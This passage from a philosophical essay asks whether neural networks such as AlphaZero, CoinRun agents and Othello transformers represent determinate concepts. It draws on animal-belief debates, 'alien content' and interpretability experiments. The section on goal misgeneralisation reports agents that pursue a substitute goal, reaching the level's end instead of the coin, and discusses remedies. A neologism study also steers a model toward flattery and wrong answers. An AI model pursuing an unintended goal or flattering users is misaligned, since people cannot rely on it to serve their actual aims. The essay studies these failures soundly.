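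They also think that we can recognise that an animal has beliefs before we know what it believes, by looking at how tightly its states are tied to one kind of behaviour. Some ants carry a dead nestmate out of the nest whenever they detect a certain acid, so we can predict what an ant will do once we know it has detected the acid. A person's belief that the sun is shining predicts very little by itself, because she may go to the beach if she wants a tan or stay at home if she is worried about skin cancer.

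Learning alone does not make a state belief-like. The piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, can learn which people are dangerous, but this learning affects only when it puts on the display. Rats in a maze with eight arms are better candidates for having belief-like states. They can learn that if they find ordinary food in one arm in the morning, there will be chocolate in a different arm at midday. Starzak and Newen argue that the rats combine separate information about food, place and time, and can rearrange it when the maze changes.

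On their account, a state is more like a belief the more freely it combines with other information and different desires. It should also have some internal structure, so that an animal can represent one object as having several properties, and it should change in response to new evidence. These features come in degrees, so the account does not draw a line between believers and everything else. Starzak and Newen regard this as an advantage, but it lets a sceptic say that a state with very little flexibility is too unlike a belief for the word to help.

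### From dogs to networks

In *Rational Animals*, Davidson asked what makes an animal "or anything else" rational, and he left open whether computers fail to be rational only because of their origins. If his third argument works, a chess network without language has no beliefs. But a researcher can say that one of its states represents king safety without claiming that the network believes anything. The argument would count against her claim only if representing something also required having beliefs.

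The argument about networks of belief is harder to avoid, because it concerns what a state is about. It seems to count more against image networks than against chess networks. A network that labels photographs of dogs may have nothing that connects those pictures with living, eating or barking, and is much like Fido with his bone. The concept of a knight in chess depends almost entirely on the rules of the game and on how pieces affect one another. A chess network can be sensitive to many of these relations, even though it has no information about horses or medieval soldiers. But this sensitivity does not show that the network organises the relations as a player does, which Stich would require before we could put its content into our words.

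The replies that defend such claims about animals give less support to claims about networks. Stich's case for animal belief relied partly on the evolutionary links between people and other animals, which networks lack. Starzak and Newen appeal to abilities that humans and many animals share, such as keeping track of objects that persist through time. A dog gets hungry, perceives the same object by sight, smell and touch, and can use what it learns about the object in many ways. The ball-seeking robot's state *s* only makes it approach, so this state resembles the plover's representation of a predator more than the rats' knowledge of the maze.

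AlphaZero falls between these cases. Information about an exposed king can affect its choice among many different moves, depending on where the other pieces are. But AlphaZero has only one aim, so unlike a human player, it could not use the same information to lose on purpose or to give a beginner a chance. After training, it also learns nothing from one game that it could use in the next. An image classifier that only assigns labels is even less flexible, since it has no aims for its information to serve.

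Gozzano suggests another way to compare such systems. A water gauge indicates that there is water in a tank, and it cannot be wrong if it is working properly. Malcolm's dog is wrong about the oak although nothing in the dog is broken. We would repair a faulty gauge, but we could correct the dog by showing it the cat in the maple. This suggests that the dog's state has content beyond what a gauge indicates. If *s* is active when the robot sees a red ball in green light and stops being active when the robot sees the same ball in daylight, more information has corrected *s*. If *s* stayed active however the robot looked at the ball, and only retraining changed this, *s* would look more like a gauge in need of repair. The comparison is imperfect, because retraining also gives the network new information.

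### What evidence could settle

Experiments can show how many kinds of behaviour a state affects, whether further observation corrects it, and whether the system can separate colour from shape as the parrot did. They can also test Davidson's third premise, since evidence that infants or monkeys have the concept of belief would show that the concept does not require language. Such results would not show whether belief requires the concept of belief, how many connected states a system needs before one of them is about a cat, or whether a state can have a content that no English sentence expresses. People who agree about all the results could still disagree about these questions, because they disagree about what belief and content are.

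Nobody has shown that systems without language have no contents. The sceptics are more convincing when they warn that an English label implies connections that the system may lack. For example, "has the concept of a dog" suggests far more than "responds to pictures of dogs", and an image network may do only the second.

Some sceptics would not be persuaded even if a label helped predict what a system will do. *Animal Belief* (1998) accepts that treating a dog as if it had beliefs may be the best way to explain its behaviour, but denies that this shows the dog literally has beliefs. Someone with this view could use "king safety" to predict AlphaZero's moves and still maintain that the label describes nothing AlphaZero represents.

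## The view that the network has concepts for which people have no word

Stich found that no English sentence fitted what guided Fido's digging, and concluded that there might be no fact about what Fido believed. Such a state might instead have a definite content that people cannot express. Cappelen and Dever (2024) call this alien content and argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that AI systems could have it.

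Their main example is a hypothetical data-mining system. People in a community have started dying younger, and nobody knows why. Researchers give the system medical records, weather data, court rulings, social media posts and traffic records. It identifies one crucial factor and several instances of it, including hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor could be a parasite that thrives in certain weather, which we could describe in familiar terms. It could be a disease that nobody has noticed, which would only need a name. But it could also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that none of our words or phrases covers exactly the right cases.

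The ball-seeking robot's state *s* could represent a category that includes every green ball, no red cubes, only some of the green cubes, and only some of the red balls, in a pattern that no description of ours captures. All four candidate contents would then be wrong. *Green* and *green or ball-shaped* would include green cubes that don't belong in the category, while *ball-shaped* and *green and ball-shaped* would leave out green cubes that do.

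A supervaluationist would count a label as true if it is true on every candidate. If the content is alien, the right candidate is not on the list. "Green" then only approximates what *s* represents, as 3.14 approximates π, though it may be close enough for most purposes. The weak claim that *s* represents some property that separated targets from distractors in training is still true, because the alien property also separated them.

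### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways, bridging and integration, to deal with a content that we cannot translate. Bridging means finding a human content that can stand in for the alien one. The two might be similar. The philosopher Gottlob Frege thought that two people rarely attach exactly the same sense to a name, but can still communicate if the senses are close enough. Alternatively, one content might be part of the other. A description of a painting conveys only some of what the painting shows, and "king safety" might likewise capture only part of a richer concept in AlphaZero.

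Even if the human and alien contents neither resemble each other nor overlap, there may be a systematic way to pair them. For example, someone who says "ouch" expresses pain but, on one view, doesn't state anything that could be true or false. We can still pair each "ouch" with the statement "I am in pain". A listener who treated the two as equivalent would miss a difference in meaning but understand most of what mattered. To find such pairings for AI systems, Cappelen and Dever would look at the roles contents play for us, such as explaining our actions. They admit that these roles are very human, so we would first need to describe them in a way that also applies to machines.

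Integration means adopting the system's category under a new word. We could stipulate that "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", but we would learn almost nothing from doing so. Someone who knows no Greek could likewise stipulate that a word means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means. Cappelen and Dever instead want "gloobish" to mean the property itself. On their view, our deference to the system explains how the word came to have that meaning. Putnam's word "elm" worked this way, since it meant elms and not "whatever the experts call an elm".

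People may not be able to defer to a machine in this way. Deferring to an expert may involve respecting her and thinking that she knows more, and an AI system may not know anything. Even if people can defer to an AI system, deference might fix meanings only when one person defers to another.

A new word also leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. If "gloobish" means "activates *s*", then *s* can never be wrong about whether something is gloobish. If it means "has the property that *s* represents", then *s* can be wrong, but we still need a theory of content to say when.

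### Whether anyone could recognise an alien content

In 1974 Donald Davidson argued against the idea of concepts that we could never translate into our own. He thought we count something as a language only because we can interpret it. If we could translate none of it, we would have no reason to think it meant anything. If we could translate all of it except a small part, we couldn't tell whether the speakers had a different concept or just a different opinion about something familiar.

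Cappelen and Dever reply that we might see that a system sorts things intelligently even if none of our categories sorts them the same way. They also point out that interpreters using Davidson's method look for beliefs, desires and rational action. A system with none of these might still have contents, which those interpreters would miss.

The first reply is convincing for the data-mining system. If its factor also predicted early deaths in communities that were not in its data, the system would have found something real, whatever we called it. The second reply explains why one test for content might fail but does not supply another, which Cappelen and Dever accept that they need. They imagine someone who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, and that the position of its quartz crystals gives it this meaning. To rule this out, they ask whether the facts that supposedly give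 something its content could actually do so. For example, if a content is a condition that the world may or may not meet, those facts have to explain why it is one condition and not another, and the position of the crystals doesn't explain this.

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, compares the data-mining example with "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it by then. "Grue" is strange, but it applies to some things and not to others, just as "green" does, so Eklund does not count the example as alien. He uses "alien" only for languages with a different structure. The parts of their sentences might not work like names or predicates, or their sentences might not be true or false at all. Cappelen and Dever also consider such cases, such as a map-making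 system that keeps redesigning its maps until no person can read them.

A language can look unfamiliar without being alien in Eklund's sense. For example, "mortal senile wise" could be a complete sentence in some language and mean only that something is mortal, senile and wise. Conversely, a chatbot's sentences could look like ordinary English but have a quite different structure. Eklund believes alien languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument that they aren't.

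By his standard, a chess concept that applies to some positions and not to others is not alien, however hard it is to describe. But a researcher who called such a concept "king safety" would still be mislabeling it. This is the kind of concept researchers have tried to find in AlphaZero.

### Extracting unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts without using human labels. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning useful information with everything irrelevant removed, and assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space.

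They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so for each position the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred with others that it judged worse. They looked for a list of weights **v** such that, at each step,

**v**·**z**⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻

where **z**⁺ is the list of activations in the preferred continuation and **z**⁻ is the list at the same depth in a worse one. A direction that meets this condition might represent something that AlphaZero was trying to achieve. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They also kept the weights small overall, which tends to leave most of them at zero.

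Many of the resulting directions represented familiar concepts or fitted only a single position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, they collected further positions that met the same condition, which they called prototypes. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the trained network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this version to imitate the trained network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

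Students that learned from a concept's prototypes improved much more than students that learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But they also got better at random positions, so some of what they learned was probably not specific to the concept.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, then did the same with positions from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The researchers then tried to reconstruct each concept's direction using a limited number of directions from one set of games at a time. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 initial concepts,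 about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty score is objective, but it doesn't directly measure whether people have a concept. It compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and a grandmaster might know an idea that rarely comes up in human games. Schut and colleagues also count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so a concept that only combines familiar ideas in an unusual way could pass the filter.

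### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player studied three or four concepts, with different concepts for different players. The study had three phases:

1. The player tried to solve four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, together with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated.
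3. The player tried to solve four new puzzles for each concept.

The researchers divided the puzzles randomly between the first and third phases. They did not define the concepts or tell the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
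| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The article gives the fourth player's second score as 7 out of 15, but both the improvement it reports and the percentages in the preprint fit 7 out of 16.

Together, the players' correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. They improved on eight concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight gains, two losses and three unchanged scores add up to 11 extra puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figures.

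One player went from zero to two correct answers out of four on a concept that the researchers discuss in detail. In one puzzle for this concept, the player moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the player had chosen. The pawn move matters several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king vulnerable, and would be losing without that weakness. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares White to advance a pawn near its own king.

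Schut and colleagues describe this concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for longer-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They also found that its direction was related to the directions for familiar concepts such as *space*. But they concede that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

The improvement could have other causes. With so few puzzles, the second set might have been easier by chance. The players might also have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, although Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. The study, which they call a proof of concept, had no control group. The researchers could have shown some players solutions for one concept and tested them on another, much as they compared students that learned from prototypes with students that learned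 from random positions. The scores may also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* reports that in the third phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

### What the players may have learned

Researchers could use this method to support a claim about a concept that nobody can state. They can identify the concept's vehicle, use it to select new examples, and check whether someone who has studied earlier examples does better on the new ones. If the players had improved more on puzzles from the concepts they studied than on equally difficult puzzles from other concepts, this would have been good evidence that AlphaZero's directions group positions in a way that people can learn. It would also have answered part of Davidson's objection by giving the researchers a reason to think they had found a concept before they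 could translate it.

Even then, the players might not have learned the same concept that AlphaZero has. Learning from examples avoids the need for a definition, but four solved puzzles fit many different rules, just as the green ball and the red cube fit all four candidate contents of *s*. A player might have learned a rule that usually recommends the same moves as AlphaZero's but recommends different ones in some positions.

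AlphaZero may instead have familiar concepts but weight them in unfamiliar ways. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* suggests that the general rules people learn, such as bringing the king to safety early, influence what they look for in a position. AlphaZero seems to give less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and active pieces. The preprint uses this difference to explain why a player missed AlphaZero's move on the concept that the player apparently did not learn. A difference in priorities can therefore look like a difference in concepts, which is the problem Davidson described.

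Changing the activations could provide evidence that does not depend on what people learn. In one experiment in the preprint, the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations along directions for strategic themes that people had already labelled. This could improve AlphaZero's success on puzzles with those themes, most of all when the directions fitted the labels well. The result supports the method of finding directions, but because the themes were familiar, it doesn't show that the 13 new concepts affect AlphaZero's moves.

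### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly because any description in ordinary language will resemble familiar ideas, and they suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining such terms as a general way to understand AI systems. They assume that human and machine concepts categorize the world differently, even where they seem to match. For example, researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentimentₘ", with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has discovered.

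*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* raised a similar problem in 2021, for systems that use a set of human terms to interpret what people show them. If the set lacks the right concept, the system may produce an explanation in the terms it has and never detect the gap. Researchers who try one definition of king safety after another could make the same mistake.

One objection is that we can always describe a new concept with the words we already have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. It would be tiresome to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, and without the word "house" we could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for new words, but it rests on convenience. Unlike Cappelen and Dever's example, it does not require contents that people cannot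 express.

They also cite the grandmaster study as showing that people can learn alien concepts, but the study was small and had no control group, so it cannot establish this.

In a later experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small language model from Google. They trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. For one word, each training example had a question that ended by using the word to request a kind of answer, followed by a single-sentence answer. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and those in the training examples averaged 1.2. On new questions, the trained word closed 98% of that gap. Across seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, the trained words closed an average of 92% of the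 gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant. To check its answers, they replaced the new word in the prompt with Gemma's description and measured whether the description had the same effect. The longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, and the best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. The word also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it makes these models brief but does not mean "brief" to people. The answers could be shorter because the models associate "lack" with the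 familiar concept of brevity, or because they associate it with some wider category that includes both brevity and absence and has no English name.

A description can also pass this test without having the same content as the new word. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as producing incomplete or incoherent ones. Incoherent answers are usually wrong, but a wrong answer can also be clear. Yet Gemma's longer description of this word closed 127% of the gap, so it produced higher scores for wrongness than the training examples had.

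In most of these experiments, the researchers taught the model a word for a concept they could already describe. One word came closer to naming a machine's concept, because its training examples were answers to which a stronger model gave a higher probability. The researchers report that new words could control this probability, whereas examples in the prompt generally could not.

Researchers cannot repeat these experiments on AlphaZero, because it has no vocabulary to add a word to and cannot answer questions about what a word means. Researchers could coin a word for one of its concepts, but only people would use the word, and those people would have to learn it from chess positions, as the grandmasters did.

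## Do training and new situations single out one content?

AlphaZero cannot answer questions about its concepts, but researchers can test a network in situations where the candidate contents would lead to different behaviour. For example, they could show the ball-seeking robot a green cube or a red ball. The best-known experiment of this kind uses a video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

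In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward. The network earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so a network would have earned the same reward whether it aimed for the coin or for the end of the level.

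The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The network still played competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a network keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and their network collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A character that keeps moving right will often hit the coin by accident. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the network did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, it kept jumping against the end wall while the coin was in view behind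 it.

Two other results suggest that the coin had little or no influence. Langosco and colleagues compared 950 images from different stages of the levels and found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the network's estimate of its future reward. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) examined the internals of a network trained on the same game and found signs that it did not represent the coin at all.

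Even with the coin ruled out, the network might have learned to move right or to reach a tall wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these possibilities by letting the character pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. It had learned from the same levels as the part that chooses moves but generalised differently, so "the network's concept of its goal" could refer to what either part learned. The experiment also doesn't distinguish *move right* from *move away from the start*, because the character always started on the left.

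### When training breaks the tie

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in only 2% of the training levels made the networks much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and higher percentages had a larger effect. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues replicated the original result, then tried spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level. The network trained this way went for coins anywhere.

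The second result is surprising, because training had still not determined what the network should do about a coin near the start. The network could have earned full reward with the rule "go to the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, and otherwise go to the end", but it learned a simpler rule. Researchers call a network's tendency to learn some of the rules that fit its training, and not others, its inductive bias. The training and this bias together produced coin-seeking, not the training alone.

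A few levels that separate two goals may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) scales the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a share *α* of the training levels separates the intended goal from a substitute, such as reaching the end. A network that pursues the substitute does perfectly in all the other levels, so its average reward is at most *α* below the best possible. If training stops once the network is within *ε* of the best possible average, and *α* ≤ *ε*, the network may still be pursuing the substitute. With *α* = 0.01 and *ε* = 0.02, for example, it could run to the end of every level and still be close enough to the best average for training to stop. The proof shows only that this can happen, and in CoinRun, separating the goals in 2% of levels made a large difference.

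Their remedy is to keep training the network on the levels where its score is furthest below the best possible. If the network runs past coins, these will be levels with the coin in the middle. In their experiments with simple grid worlds, networks trained this way misgeneralised less often, though some still did. The remedy works only if someone can create the separating levels and reward the right behaviour in them.

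If a network was trained on such levels and still runs past the coin, its training and its behaviour support different contents. A teleosemantic theorist, who holds that a state's content depends on what training selected it for, could then say that the network represents the coin and makes mistakes. Someone who goes by the network's behaviour would say that it represents the end of the level.

### Colour against shape

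Langosco and colleagues also ran a test much like the robot's. They trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way, so colour affected its choice more than shape did.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale. They trained 108 networks to find objects such as a red cross in a maze. Twelve networks learned a single goal, and the rest learned a second goal after the first. They then tested every network on all 276 pairs of objects drawn from 24 combinations of colour and shape, some of them new, using 100 mazes for each pair.

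The networks could have behaved erratically, since nothing in their training said what to do with two objects. But their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each network, and took the probability that the network would choose object A over object B to be

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Under this formula, an object that scores one point more than its rival wins about 73% of the time. The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object a network would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs.

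In these networks, shape tended to matter more than colour, and crosses mattered most. The result with the yellow gem was the opposite, so we can't assume that networks in general prefer one or the other. When the two goals shared a feature, such as both being crosses, the network learned to value the second goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two training stages could also significantly change its final preferences. Two networks can therefore earn rewards for the same objects and still treat a new object differently.

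Preferences like these don't fit neatly into the robot's table of four candidates, where each content either applies to an item or does not. A network might prefer green balls to red balls, red balls to green cubes, and green cubes to red cubes. Its choice between a red ball and a green cube shows which feature matters more, but not whether the object it passes over also counts as a target, because the network might approach either one if it were alone.

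### Planetary orbits

We can also find out which distinctions a network makes by giving it a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, fine-tune copies of a trained network, training each copy a little further on a small set of new examples. They use 100 sets of 100 examples, then compare the copies' answers on other inputs. Whatever the new task, the copies should tend to give the same answer for two situations that the original network represents as the same, and often different answers for two that it represents as different.

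The first test concerned planets. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits in the 17th century and could predict them accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies, which also let him calculate other things, such as forces. A network that predicts orbits well might represent something like Kepler's patterns or something like Newton's quantities.

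Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned copies to calculate simple functions of quantities from Newtonian mechanics. The copies often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in similar states.

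The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. They searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when they applied it to a simple program that had the true masses and distances.

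The network's poor results on this test do not seem to be due to missing information about mass. The network needs a planet's mass to calculate the force, and the orbits barely reveal it, because a light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. But the network also did badly on the planets of our own solar system when Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose orbits do reveal the masses, and the results were nearly identical.

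*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces these failures to missing inductive biases. In the network it examines, the internal codes for nearby positions were often far apart. With a few general constraints, such as smoothness in space and reliance on the recent past, a transformer learned the Newtonian model from orbits. The number of earlier positions it could use also affected which model it learned. So the training data alone did not determine the content, as with coins in the last fifth of a level.

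### Othello boards and legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on a board, and a move can flip some of the opponent's tiles. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict the next move from the list of moves so far. Each type's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time. A network could do this by representing the whole board or by representing only the set of legal next moves, which is the same for some quite different boards.

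To test this, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned copies of the networks to predict the labels. They scored how consistently the copies treated the same board when it was reached by different orders of moves, and how well they told different boards apart. On both measures, 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.703 for consistency and 0.624 for telling boards apart. A transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning the game had not improved consistency and had made the transformer worse at telling boards apart.

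The networks found it especially hard to tell two boards apart when the legal moves were the same:

| Type of network | Telling boards apart, same legal moves | Telling boards apart, different legal moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

The difference is statistically significant for all five types. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced still had the correct legal moves. They conclude that the networks are biased towards the legal moves rather than the board itself.

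This is good evidence against the full board as the exact content, but it doesn't show that the content is the set of legal moves. If a network represented only legal moves, it would not distinguish boards with the same legal moves, and the scores in the middle column would be close to 0. The transformer's consistency score of 0.703 counts against both candidates, since the same board always has the same legal moves, whatever order the tiles were placed in.

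The networks also carry over information that the legal moves leave out. After fine-tuning to decide whether a board has more black or white tiles, the transformer that had learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear probe recovers the board from a similar network with a score of 0.986 when the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty". The network may hold much information about the board but rely on only some of it when it learns a new task from few examples.

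The results also depend on how many examples the copies receive. Going from 10 examples to 500 raised the transformer's score for telling boards apart from 0.363 to 0.853 and lowered its consistency score from 0.862 to 0.578. Fine-tuning changes the network, so the copies given more examples may have learned distinctions that the original did not make.

### Whether the state meant that all along

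Quine's linguist would face a similar problem if she found a case that separated two of her translations. Suppose she shows a speaker something so unusual that "rabbit" is true of it and "undetached rabbit part" is false, and he says "gavagai". She can't tell from his answer whether the word meant "rabbit" all along, or whether nothing in his earlier use settled the matter and he has just extended the word to a new kind of case.

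One response is to treat two meanings as the same for practical purposes if no situation the speaker would normally meet distinguishes them. This is sensible for rabbits and their undetached parts, but less satisfying for a network that is about to leave its training environment. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the difference between *coin* and *end of the level* began to matter only when someone moved the coin.

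If a network learns during a test, the test may create a disposition rather than reveal one. The networks in Langosco and colleagues' main test had seen no moved coins in training, but their weights did not change while they played, so the test revealed how they were already disposed to respond to a moved coin. Vafa and colleagues trained their copies further as part of the test, so some of what they measured may be new.

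Armstrong and colleagues describe a case where new information clearly singled out one content. Their method is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check it. It compared the training levels with unrewarded levels in which the coin had moved, and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A network trained to pursue the average of the two collected the coin in 65.42% of levels. A person then looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose the coin, and further training on that hypothesis raised the figure to 71.70%. The choice settled what the new network would pursue, but it would be odd to conclude that the original network had been pursuing the coin all along.

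Even in a network that learns nothing during the test, a state's disposition to become active is not the same as its content. If *s* becomes active at a green cube, it may represent *green* and be right, or represent *ball-shaped* and be wrong, as when someone mistakes a cow for a horse at night. Whether *s* had its meaning all along therefore depends partly on one's view of content.

### How the five positions read the green cube

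Suppose engineers stop training the robot and show it a green cube, which it approaches. It then drives past a red ball. Both responses match *green* in the table.

Someone who thinks *s* has one exact content will treat the result as evidence that colour activated *s* in training and shape did not. On Neander's view, *s* therefore meant *green* before anyone produced the cube. On Millikan's view, *s* meant *target* before and after, and the only open question is whether it represented the cube correctly. Neither would say that the test extended the meaning of *s*, because the robot has learned nothing new.

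Interpretivists hold that the best interpretation has to fit what the robot would do as well as what it has done. *Green* was therefore a better interpretation than *ball-shaped* even before the test, although nobody knew it. An interpretivist who counted only past behaviour would have to say that the content changed on the day of the test, which is hard to believe when nothing inside the robot had changed. A test with one cube is not conclusive, because Dennett allows a real pattern to have exceptions.

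The supervaluationist needs to know whether these dispositions help determine content. If they do, *ball-shaped* was never an admissible content, and we judged "*s* applies to a green cube" indeterminate only because we did not know about the dispositions. If only the rewards in training matter, all four candidates remain admissible and the sentence is still indeterminate, even as the robot drives towards the cube. The meaning would be extended only if the engineers resumed training and rewarded the robot for approaching green cubes.

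A sceptic can accept that *s* responds to colour and not to shape. But asking whether *s* meant *green* all along assumes that it meant something, which the sceptic denies. Stich thought that even a complete list of what makes Fido treat something as a bone would not tell us what Fido believes, so a longer list of the cubes and balls that *s* responds to would not persuade him that *s* means anything.

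If *s* has an alien content, *green* may fit the robot's behaviour towards this cube but not towards the next. The robot might approach large green cubes but not small ones, or only those it sees from certain angles. Brown and Young's results give this view limited support. A network's ranking of 24 objects need not match any category we have a word for, but Brown and Young could describe much of the pattern by how strongly the network valued familiar colours and shapes.

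### Which candidates a new case can remove

If we ignore possible errors, a clear result on each new kind of item rules out half of the remaining patterns of response. Training left four patterns for the green cube and the red ball. Two remain once the robot approaches the cube, and one remains once it ignores the ball. *Green* and *not red* both fit that pattern, but a blue cube would separate them. Researchers could go on to test turquoise cubes, distant cubes and cubes in fog, and they would never run out of tests. At some point they have to make a judgement about the network's inductive bias by deciding that the remaining candidates are too strange for it to have learned.

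We also learn little from a new case if the network simply stops working. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how likely an agent would be to take a given path through a grid if it were pursuing a goal, and how likely if it were only reacting to the square in front of it. The probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the goal's old position, and 0.0674 for paths that mostly wandered at random after a change of starting point. If the robot drives in circles when it sees a green cube, that is a poor reason to remove *green* from the list.

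Some candidates would survive every test of this kind. Langosco and colleagues cite a distinction that Amin and Singh drew in 2016 for methods that infer a goal from behaviour. Two goals that fit the behaviour so far may recommend different actions in some other situation, as with the coin and the end of the level, or they may recommend the same actions everywhere. Doubling every reward, for example, never changes which action is best. Likewise, no new situation would separate "e4 is occupied" from "d4 is the mirror image of an occupied square" as descriptions of a chess state.

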